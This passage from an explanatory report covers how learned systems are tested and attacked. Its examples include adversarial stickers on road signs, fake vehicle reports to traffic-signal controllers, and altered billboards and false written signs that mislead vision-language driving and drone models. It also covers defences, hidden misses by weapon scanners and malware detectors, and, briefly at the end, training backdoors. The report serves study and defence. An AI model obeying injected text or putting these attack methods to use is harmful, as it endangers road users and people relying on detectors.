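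To rule out such a sequence, engineers must verify the network together with a mathematical model of how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left this for later work. Solvers can now do it for some simple systems. In the 2026 competition, two solvers settled all 80 problems about whether a learned controller keeps a simplified drone stable. But those problems represent the drone with a small neural network trained to imitate a real drone's motion, so the results apply to a real drone only if the imitation is accurate. A model for collision avoidance would also have to cover what the intruder might do. These limits are one reason engineers still rely on simulation and backup controllers.

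### Why runway detection is harder

A system that finds a runway with a camera must report where the runway is whenever it is visible. The required output is easy to define mathematically, because the aircraft's position and the camera's angle determine where the runway's corners should appear in the image. But the input set X would have to contain every possible image of a visible runway, in any light and weather, with worn paint or rain on the lens, and nobody has a formula that separates these images from all others. The National Academies committee likewise notes that it is unclear how to specify that an image contains a car.

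Researchers instead prove the narrower claim that the network's answer for one image stays the same when every pixel is allowed to change by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues describe a version for object detection, in which at least one of the network's boxes must still find the same object. The images are only 52 by 52 pixels, and the problem's designers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. Even so, each image contains 8,112 numbers, compared with five inputs for an ACAS Xu network. A one-megapixel colour camera on an aircraft would produce three million numbers per image.

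Proofs about more realistic changes cover very little. In one set of problems from the 2026 competition, the camera moves or rotates slightly in an indoor scene. Three solvers settled 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, one network generates distorted images of handwritten digits, and solvers check that a different network still reads them correctly. Developers could try this with fog on a runway, but the proof would cover only the fog that the image-generating network can produce.

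Solvers also struggle with some image networks that are small by current standards. The best solver settled 63% of a set of 60 problems that the competition's organisers chose partly for their difficulty. The National Academies committee concluded that developers of large vision networks have to rely on testing.

### Misheard instructions from air traffic control

A test can also set the wrong requirement, because its score can treat a dangerous mistake and a harmless one as equal. Air traffic controllers give instructions by radio, and pilots read them back to confirm. A language model could check these exchanges for mistakes. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) points out that a wrong callsign can give a clearance to the wrong aircraft, and a wrong runway can lead an aircraft onto a runway it has no permission to enter.

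Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested eight language models on 500 real instructions. Forty controllers from China, Singapore and India rated how serious different errors would be, and the researchers turned the ratings into weights. Callsigns, runways and altitudes have a weight of 1, conditions such as "after passing RIVER" have 0.5, and the name of the next controller has 0.2. For each action in an instruction, the new score is

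exp( Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

where wᵢ is the weight of item i, mᵢ is 1 if the model got the item right and 0 if not, and ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Because the formula in effect multiplies the items together, correct minor items cannot make up for a serious mistake. Suppose an instruction contains a callsign, a runway and a condition, and the model gets one of them wrong.

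| Mistake | Share of items correct | Weighted average | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed condition | 67% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Wrong runway | 67% | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The best model without extra instructions or training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, averaged 0.737 on a standard measure and 0.541 on the new one. The new measure is harsher by design, which explains some of the gap. GPT-5.4 got every action and every required item right in only 44% of instructions. The new measure correlated better with controllers' ratings of 200 outputs (0.68, compared with 0.44 for the standard measure).

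Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*, reports on research presented at a conference in October 2026, in which models could get a perfect semantic score of 1.0 while misidentifying a runway number or altitude. No model averaged above 0.773 on the standard measure, so the perfect scores were probably for individual instructions. Any score that checks whether a model found a runway number in the right place, but not whether the number is correct, can miss this kind of mistake.

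Training with extra weight on the serious items raised the new score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.109 to 0.686. Ordinary training on the same task raised it to 0.515. The models still had trouble with conditions. "Climb to FL350" and "climb to FL350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but a pilot who misses the condition may climb too early.

A second test used 1,000 pilot readbacks, 700 of which contained a deliberate error. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus had almost identical scores on the first test, but on this one GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46% of cases and Qwen-Plus in 5%. Qwen3-8B, after training for this task, still rated it too low in 8%. These rates do not predict performance in real traffic, where errors are much less common. The researchers also did not have the budget to test all the current commercial models.

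## Inputs altered to deceive a model

The air traffic models made mistakes on ordinary instructions and on errors that real pilots might make. Someone can also cause a mistake on purpose by altering an input until the model misreads it. Researchers have done this to models that handle road signs, medical images and traffic reports, mostly in laboratories or simulations. Most of the road-sign attacks failed when a team tried them on four commercially available cars.

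### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by no more than a set amount so that the model gets it wrong. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the standard definition. If f is the model, x the original input and y its correct answer, then an altered input x′ is an adversarial example when

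‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the limit. Researchers measure size in several ways, including the largest change to any single pixel value and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If three pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the largest change is 0.2 and the L2 norm is 0.3.

The limit ensures that the right answer stays the same. If someone paints a stop sign completely white, a model that fails to see a stop sign has not been deceived in this sense, because a driver wouldn't see one either. With physical objects, researchers often limit where the change can go instead of how strong it is. Stickers on a stop sign are easy to see, but people can still read the sign.

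### Why a good average does not rule them out

An accuracy figure is an average over the images in a test set, and deliberately altered images almost never turn up there by chance.

Suppose a model adds up 10,000 small signals from an image, and camera noise moves each one up or down by 0.01 at random. Most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 1. If all 10,000 changes are in the same direction, the total moves by 100. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like a sum over very small changes. A model can therefore handle ordinary noise correctly for years and still give a wrong answer for an image that looks identical to one it gets right.

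Raff and colleagues point to a second cause, which resembles the shortcuts in hospital X-rays. Models learn to use features that are weakly correlated with the correct answer. These features improve a model's average score but have little to do with the object itself, and an attacker can change them without changing what a person sees.

How well an attack works depends on the attacker's access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and how its developers trained it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. An attacker who cannot query the model can design the alteration on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attacks that always worked with full access worked no more than 33% of the time with partial knowledge.

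### Road signs in the laboratory

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made this subject famous with a white-box attack on a research model, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the model gave the wrong answer they had chosen for every laboratory image and for 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving vehicle.

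That model was a classifier, which only names the sign in a picture. A car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection after Eykholt's group circulated an early version of its work. Researchers, including Eykholt's group, then developed attacks on detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against the sign recognition in a commercial car, in real driving conditions and without access to the car's model. The paper describes this as the first such attack on a commercial system.

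### Road signs and cars on sale

Testing several car models gives a better idea of how common a weakness is than testing one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four models from leading US brands, from the 2023 and 2024 model years, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They presented the study at NDSS 2025, a major computer security conference.

The team recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, and designed each one on two research models. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, with one car able to recognise both. Testing each attack from each model on these five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations. The researchers drove each car past each altered sign three times and checked whether the sign appeared on the car's display at the right moment.

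The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers' own transfer tests was 51.6%. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised every altered speed limit sign. One of them used the detector attack from Eykholt's group, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time between research models. A product can be more vulnerable than the laboratory models, although most of these products were much less vulnerable.

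Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory of signs is part of the explanation. They showed a sign to each of four cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign.

Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a stop sign, and an attack hides the sign 80% of the time at each. The sign stays hidden all five times only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. Repeated chances help an attacker who uses a fake sign, because one detection is enough. If the car detects the fake sign 20% of the time at each chance, it will register the sign at least once 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time.

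The team recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks on research models, with full access, to allow for this.

| Attack published in | Average success across distances | Success against a system with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not remember stop signs resisted every attack, and the car that the attacks fooled did remember them. Differences between the cars' models and the research models probably matter too, but outsiders can't check because the manufacturers keep their systems closed.

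The low success rate also leaves out fake-sign attacks, which memory makes easier, because the team did not try them on the four cars. When the team transferred the 2019 method between research models and allowed for memory, fake signs succeeded 64.2% of the time and hidden signs 12.4%.

The tests were limited to a rooftop car park, in sunshine, at 5 mph, with only three runs per combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in 16, so any single "never worked" result is uncertain, although 84 failures across 28 combinations are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems generous, because it counts every car sold by the brands involved and they tested only one model from each.

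The test also measured only what appeared on the display, so it did not show that any car would drive through a stop sign. In cars of this kind, the driver can still see the sign.

### Medical images

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson and Kohane, 2018) describes white-box and black-box attacks on models in three areas of medicine. Both kinds of attack were highly successful. The targets were classifiers chosen to represent medical models, not products in use at a hospital. A version that Finlayson, Kohane and others published in *Science* in 2019 brought the problem to a wider audience.

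The National Academies committee cites this research as evidence that changes invisible to a radiologist can make a model miss a tumour or report disease in a healthy organ. It reproduces an example from the *Science* article in which rotating an image also led to a wrong diagnosis. Rotation needs no special design, so a careless technician could cause the same error.

Researchers disagree about who would find it worthwhile to alter medical scans to deceive a model. Raff and colleagues argue that someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans could more easily alter the patient's record. This is a good objection to the scenario of an intruder who wants a patient misdiagnosed. Finlayson and Kohane were more concerned about fraud, for which they think the US health system offers strong financial incentives. A clinic that wants an insurer to pay for unnecessary treatment supplies the images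 itself, so it doesn't need to break into anything. But the clinic could instead send another patient's scan, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

### Traffic signals

Some experimental traffic signals use a learned model to decide which direction gets a green light. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulated one junction in Cologne where the model relies on reports sent by vehicles. The attacker could exaggerate the queue on one of the four approaches but could not see the model or the other approaches.

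The average wait rose from 5.3 seconds without an attack to 15.4 seconds with a smaller exaggeration and 27.2 seconds with a larger one. Nearly all the delay fell on the other three approaches. In the smaller attack, their average wait rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. To check whether other controllers shared the weakness, the team repeated the smaller attack on five separately trained controllers, and the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds.

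An earlier study, *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), considered groups of vehicles working together. Saleh and colleagues found that one false source was enough and that knowing the model barely helped the attacker. In a separate comparison, an attacker with full access caused an average wait of 17.0 seconds, against 16.4 for one without it. The weak point is therefore the unchecked reports. Saleh's team notes that other researchers had already used a similar attack on a signal controller without this kind of learned model.

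False reports cannot send crossing traffic into the junction together, because the controller can choose only from combinations of green lights that don't conflict. Even during the larger attack, drivers waited less than the 38.9 seconds they averaged under a fixed timetable, though that is a weak standard because many ordinary signals already respond to traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found 11–32% less delay with a learned controller than with a well-tuned signal of that kind. An attack that triples the average wait could easily erase an advantage of that size. According to the same study, learned control still has several problems to overcome before it is ready for the street.

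### Driving models that use language

Newer research systems for driving combine vision with a language model, which describes the scene and recommends an action in words. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three of these systems in a driving simulator with altered advertisements beside the road. They sent images to the models and read the answers, but did not use the models' parameters. In one scenario a pedestrian was crossing, and in the other a concrete barrier ran along a highway.

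The attack raised the share of frames in which the models recommended the unsafe action from 3.8–6.3% to 73.5–76.0%. The unsafe recommendations lasted an average of six to eight consecutive frames, or three to four seconds. A car's software could ignore a single odd frame, but an error lasting three seconds would persist for about 25 metres at 30 km/h.

In a second paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested advertisements designed to deceive one model on the other two. The advertisements kept 73–91% of their effect, and transferred better between two models with related vision components. If that held on the road, an attacker would not need to know which model a car used.

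There is good reason to doubt that it would hold so well, because all three models are open research systems that use a single camera, and a simulated poster has no glare or printing errors. The researchers cite earlier evidence that weaknesses found in simulation carry over to physical systems, but the commercial sign tests are a reason not to assume this. Even without an attack, the models gave bad advice in roughly one frame in 20, so they are far from fit to drive alone.

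Written words can mislead such models too. In *CHAI* (2025), a sign with false information about a dangerous roof led a simulated drone to choose that roof for landing in 92% of runs. A model can read such a sign correctly and still go wrong because it treats the text as true. Developers can't make models ignore all text, since vehicles need to follow road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes an unprotected model that turned because of an advertisement and, in another case, drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The proposed defence compares the text with the rest of the scene, and it stopped the car in the second case.

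### How much malicious use is known

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. Publicly documented malicious use is rare, and there seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal using an adversarial example to cause harm through a road sign, medical image or traffic signal.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that people who attack machine learning systems in practice use simple tactics, not the gradient calculations behind many laboratory attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Raff and colleagues examined eight prominent "real-world" attacks and found that several were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the company concerned.

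*Position: A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) cites recent evidence that attacks from the research literature occur on real systems. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* describes a database of 32 AI security incidents of all kinds, many of which resulted from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices. Malware is the clearest area of concern, because its writers have a motive to evade detection and can often get a copy of the antivirus product.

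Few attacks of this kind have been recorded, partly because they are harder to carry out than research suggests. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 practitioners, found that studies often assume access to information that attackers would not usually have. Attackers also have easier options, such as removing a stop sign instead of altering it to deceive cars. But the records are poor evidence that attacks haven't happened, because an investigator who finds that a car missed a sign may not think to check the sign for stickers.

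### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the model on altered inputs. For each example, the training algorithm first looks for a change within the limit ε that makes the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered version. In symbols, developers choose the parameters θ to minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)

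where δ is the change. The model gradually stops relying on features that a small change can reverse.

Adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging changes to inputs and trains the model on them, usually makes a model harder to attack with the kinds of changes used in training, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist them. The search can miss the worst change, and a model trained against faint changes to every pixel may still fail when someone adds a sticker. The search also has to run throughout training, and Raff and colleagues say it can multiply the computation required by 100 to more than 1,000.

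### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Unlike the solvers that check collision-avoidance networks, the method does not need to analyse the inside of the model, so it can work with much larger models.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. The noise has a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the model gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change with an L2 norm below the certified radius R can alter the result:

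R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. A random number from that curve has a 90% chance of being below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A change of size d can lower the leading answer's position on the bell curve and raise the runner-up's, each by at most d/σ.

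| Size of change | Leading answer, at least | Runner-up, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.30 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.64 | 50% | 50% |

The system has to estimate pA from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Classifying so many copies of every camera frame would also be difficult in a moving car.

More noise does not always give a larger radius. If developers double σ to 1, and the model then recognises only 70% of the noisy copies and assigns the other 30% to the runner-up class, R falls to 0.52.

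### What the radius leaves out

A radius of 0.64 is very small for an image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. A change with an L2 norm of 0.64, spread evenly over all the values, alters each by less than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and shifts each colour value by half its range has an L2 norm of 8.7, more than 13 times the radius.

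The bound therefore does not cover most stickers, and it is unlikely to cover rotation, a new camera angle, fog or a change in the light, all of which alter many pixels by a lot. It also does not cover false queue reports or misleading text. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the usual form of smoothing gives the same radius in every direction, and describes work on other shapes. These shapes may suit some changes better, but somebody still has to specify the changes in advance. The guarantee also does not mean that the answer is right, since smoothing can certify the mistake if the model confidently takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

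### What robustness costs

Models that resist attack are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues explain that these models give up weak correlations that an attacker could exploit but that are otherwise useful. The noise added in smoothing also hides fine detail. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed model classified 49% of images correctly with a guarantee against changes smaller than 0.5, while a standard classifier of the time classified about 76% correctly without a guarantee. The gap overstates the loss of ordinary accuracy, because the 49% leaves out images that the smoothed model classified correctly but could not certify.

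Raff and colleagues offer a way to decide whether a robust model is worth its loss of accuracy. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. Suppose also that the robust model is equally accurate on attacks and other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth using only if its accuracy is lower than A by less than A × p. If A is 95% and one input in 100 is an attack, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

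The result depends heavily on p and on how much damage an attack does. If an attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error but only one input in a million is an attack, it is worth giving up at most about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Raff's team concludes that most companies should instead spend their money on measures such as restricting access to the model and checking a random sample of its answers.

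For road vehicles, p is hard to estimate and varies widely. An altered sign at a busy junction exposes every passing car to the attack, and cars that share a model may all misread the sign until someone removes it.

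## Security detectors whose misses leave no record

Guards at a school with a weapon scanner search the people it flags and let the others through. The school can therefore count false alarms, but it learns of a miss only if something else reveals it, such as a tip or a stabbing. A knife that the scanner misses usually goes home in the same bag. Antivirus software has the same problem, because users have no reason to examine a file that it has passed. An altered stop sign, by contrast, stays in place, and somebody may eventually notice the stickers.

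### What the guards can count

Suppose 10,000 people walk through a scanner in a month and 20 of them carry weapons. The scanner flags 5 of the 20, along with 95 people who have nothing dangerous on them.

| | What happened | What the guards recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons flagged | 5 | 5 |
| Weapons missed | 15 | 0 |
| Harmless people flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless people not flagged | 9,885 | 9,900 |
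| Specificity | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity | 25% | 100% |

The guards' record would look the same whether nobody else had carried a weapon or a hundred others had. The record can also improve when the scanner gets worse. If the school turns down the sensitivity, the scanner might flag 40 people, 3 of them armed. The share of correct alerts rises from 5% to 7.5% and fewer people complain, but two more weapons get in each month.

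New York's police published results from a 30-day trial of weapon scanners in the subway. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 2,749 scans, no guns found and 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29%. Finding no guns could mean that no rider had one or that the scanners missed some.

Malware analysts cannot check every app by hand. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store and that an average company can manually review about 80 samples a day. The estimates are old and describe different organisations, but the gap is so large that software has to make most of the decisions.

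### Malware tests that mix old and new samples

Since researchers cannot count misses in use, they test malware detectors on collections of apps that somebody has already labelled malicious or harmless. They often report the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of malicious apps the detector flags, FP the number of harmless apps it flags, and FN the number of malicious apps it misses. A perfect detector scores 1.

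Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that two common mistakes inflated published F1 scores for Android malware detection, which had reached 0.99. They tested three published detectors on 129,000 apps spanning about three years.

One mistake is to shuffle old and new apps together before dividing them into training and test sets. Malware comes in families that share code. If a family of 100 apps first appears in 2021, a random 80–20 split puts about 80 of them in the training set, and the detector can easily recognise the other 20. In real use, the family's first apps reach phones before any analyst has labelled one, so shuffling trains the detector on labels it would not yet have.

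The other mistake is to test with an unrealistic share of malware. A detector that catches 90% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.94 on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless apps. With 9,000 harmless apps instead, false alarms rise from 20 to 180 and the score falls to 0.87.

Time-ordered evaluation avoids the shuffling mistake by training a detector on apps up to a certain date and testing it only on later ones. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a benchmark that does this. Developers train on 75,000 apps from 2017–2019, then test on four sets of 25,000 from successive periods between 2020 and 2022. Each test set has nine harmless apps for every malicious one. The benchmark summarises the F1 scores as the area under time (AUT), which is roughly their average. Scores that fall from 0.90 to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 give the same AUT as a steady 0.75, so a buyer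 also needs to see the separate scores.

Recent time-ordered tests show large declines in accuracy. *Moirae* (2026) reports on detectors trained on apps from 2011–2016. One of them, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46% accuracy on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. *MARD* (2026) puts the same detector's 2021 accuracy at 71.43%, even though CL-Malware updates itself as new apps arrive. The ten-point difference shows how much these figures depend on the test. Both papers propose rival detectors, so their researchers had little incentive to get the best out of an older one. But *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper, also reports a clear decline.

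Moirae, a rival detector, stayed about 87–92% accurate throughout, but by 2021 it was missing about 23% of malicious apps. It watches apps while they run, and some malicious apps do nothing harmful during the test. It was also not trained on the older apps, so it must rely on knowledge already in a general-purpose model. If that model learned from material published after 2021, it may have had information from the future too.

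*Better Call Graphs* (2025) found that performance fell as the gap between training and test dates grew, and that including obsolete apps could inflate results. Some of the fall may come from the changing mix of apps rather than changes in malware, since harmless apps made up 84.9% of one test set and 32.7% of a later one. Identifying a malicious app's family appears to be harder still. In *AndroTruth* (2025), one model's accuracy on later samples was 11.5% with the training data split at 2020 and 29.9% with the split at 2022.

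Retraining helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. Missed malware can also spoil the retraining if a detector's own past predictions are used as labels, because every malicious app it missed then enters the new training data as harmless.

Commercial products have weaknesses too. *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that a remote attacker could bypass detection by Cylance, an antivirus product that relies on machine learning. Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), had acknowledged in July that such models need periodic retraining and that attackers would keep looking for weaknesses, but maintained that machine learning was the most effective tool against malware. The alert is evidence that someone could mislead a deployed product,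 but not that criminals had done so.

### The case against Evolv

Evolv's Express scanners use electromagnetic fields and machine learning models to check people for weapons as they walk through. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of making false claims about the scanners. By then more than 800 schools had them.

The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials responded by raising the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means the scanners flagged half of all people without weapons, a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning.

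Evolv had advertised a test as the work of a fully independent third party. The complaint also alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024).

These remain allegations because Evolv settled and no court ruled on them. The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) states that the company neither admits nor denies the allegations. It bars Evolv from making misleading claims about its scanners and requires reliable evidence for any claim about their performance. It also let some schools cancel their contracts, but excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying. That exclusion is questionable because an ordinary trial reveals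 false alarms but not misses.

Evolv disputed the allegations, saying that the case was about past marketing and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's basic effectiveness. The settlement does leave the scanners on sale. But according to Ferguson's summary, the complaint alleged that they did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings, which is hard to describe as a complaint about marketing alone.

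The company has kept growing. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports 70 new customers in the second quarter of 2026. KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) describes a Texas student who faced charges after one of the company's scanners detected a firearm. This detection shows that the scanner can detect a gun, but not what share of guns it detects.

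### A missed gun and a false alarm

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed another student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, then killed himself. The school used Omnilert, software that looks for guns in security camera footage and sends possible detections to a person for review. It raised no alarm about the shooter's gun.

Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) reports the school district's explanation that the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert denies any malfunction. In a statement in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company said the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the one in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room. It also believed the gun had stayed hidden until the shooting. Both parties have reasons to defend themselves,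 and a wounded student has sued Omnilert.

If Omnilert's account is right, the model never received an image of the gun, so the shooting would not count as a miss in a test of the model, even though the school's system missed the gun. For example, if a camera had a clear view of a gun before anyone fired in 25% of incidents, and the model detected 95% of those guns, the system would detect only about 24% of guns in time. In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Musa cites two experts who said that no data yet prove that such software prevents school shootings.

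Much more is known about a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old holding a bag of Doritos. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the software sent the alert at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to a school police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that eight officers, several with guns drawn, confronted the student and three friends and handcuffed all four.

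Maryland's education inspector general found that the position and movement of the student's hand had triggered the alert, the Baltimore Banner reports. Omnilert had blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general also found that the software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to police. No similar count exists for guns that the software missed, because a miss creates no alert for an investigator to review.

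Because false alarms are visible, they can also determine whether a school keeps a detector. A Pennsylvania high school switched off an experimental system that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for weapons because it kept flagging binders, water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which is a poor target for the same reason as with sepsis. Weapons are so rare that a detector that never alerts would exceed 95%. The developer said the school was a test site, not an operational deployment.

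### When people adapt to the detector

Malware writers change their programs to avoid detection, which makes this distribution shift different from the kind in a hospital, which has many causes but not patients changing their symptoms to avoid a sepsis alert. *DRMD* describes malware adapting to look more like harmless software.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of one type of malware and 20% of another. At first, 900 of every 1,000 attacks use the type it catches well, so it catches 875 of the 1,000, a sensitivity of 87.5%. Attackers notice which programs get through, and soon 900 of every 1,000 attacks use the other type. The detector now catches only 275, although nothing about it has changed. Alerts have fallen by more than two-thirds, and a manager who sees only the alerts may conclude that there are fewer attacks.

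### Ways to find the misses

A school could search a random sample of the people its scanner does not flag. In the earlier example, 15 of those 9,900 people had weapons. If guards searched 500 of them at random, they would have a 46% chance of finding no weapons. If they found none, the school could say with 95% confidence only that no more than 57 of the 9,900 had weapons, so the scanner's sensitivity might be as low as 8%. Random searches also intrude on people who have done nothing suspicious. The method suits malware better, because analysts can inspect apps without searching anyone, and missed malware may be more common than missed weapons. If 2% of unflagged apps were malicious, a random sample of 300 would include about six malicious apps.

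In October 2026 a student took a gun into Kalamazoo Central High School in Michigan. The student said the school's weapon detector had gone off, but the district said it had not (Symonds, 2026, *KPS says Kalamazoo Central's weapon detectors did not detect firearm*). After a tip, a police officer searched the student's bag but did not find the gun (McNeill, 2026, *KPS holds first meeting*). The district is now raising the detector's sensitivity (Arney, 2026, *Kalamazoo Public Schools update screening procedures*). The detector may not use a learned model, but a school learns about misses in the same way with either kind of detector.

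Planted test items give a clearer answer for less work. If staff carry a dummy weapon through the scanner 60 times and it alerts 15 times, its sensitivity to that weapon is about 25%, give or take 11 percentage points. Sixty trials are enough because each includes a weapon. The result applies only to the kinds of weapons and hiding places tested. After the Nashville shooting, Omnilert's cafeteria camera detected guns that police officers had drawn. The company cites this as proof that the system worked, but it is not evidence that the system can detect hidden guns. The seller should not design the test or edit the report, given what the FTC alleged about Evolv.

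Buyers of malware detectors should at least ask for time-ordered evaluation. It still cannot count malware that nobody has identified, because those apps are labeled harmless in the test set. The newest apps are the most likely to be mislabeled, since analysts have had the least time to study them.

An independent source of detections can reveal what a scanner misses. If tips lead a school to 20 weapons over several years and the scanner had flagged 5 of them, the scanner's sensitivity is probably around 25%. The true figure would be lower if well-hidden weapons tend to go unnoticed by both the scanner and other students.

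Two layers of detection also catch more than one, as long as they don't miss the same cases. Kamol and colleagues found that detectors combining several kinds of data about an app held up better over long periods than the best detector using one kind. Nashville's school district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added Evolv scanners in its middle and high schools. If a camera detects a student's gun inside a school, staff can check whether the student passed through a scanner without an alert and, if so, record the miss.

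## Hidden behaviour planted during training

A buyer checking a learned model for a backdoor doesn't know which trigger would bring out the hidden behaviour. This makes the check harder than testing a weapon scanner, which school staff can do with a dummy knife because they know what a knife looks like.

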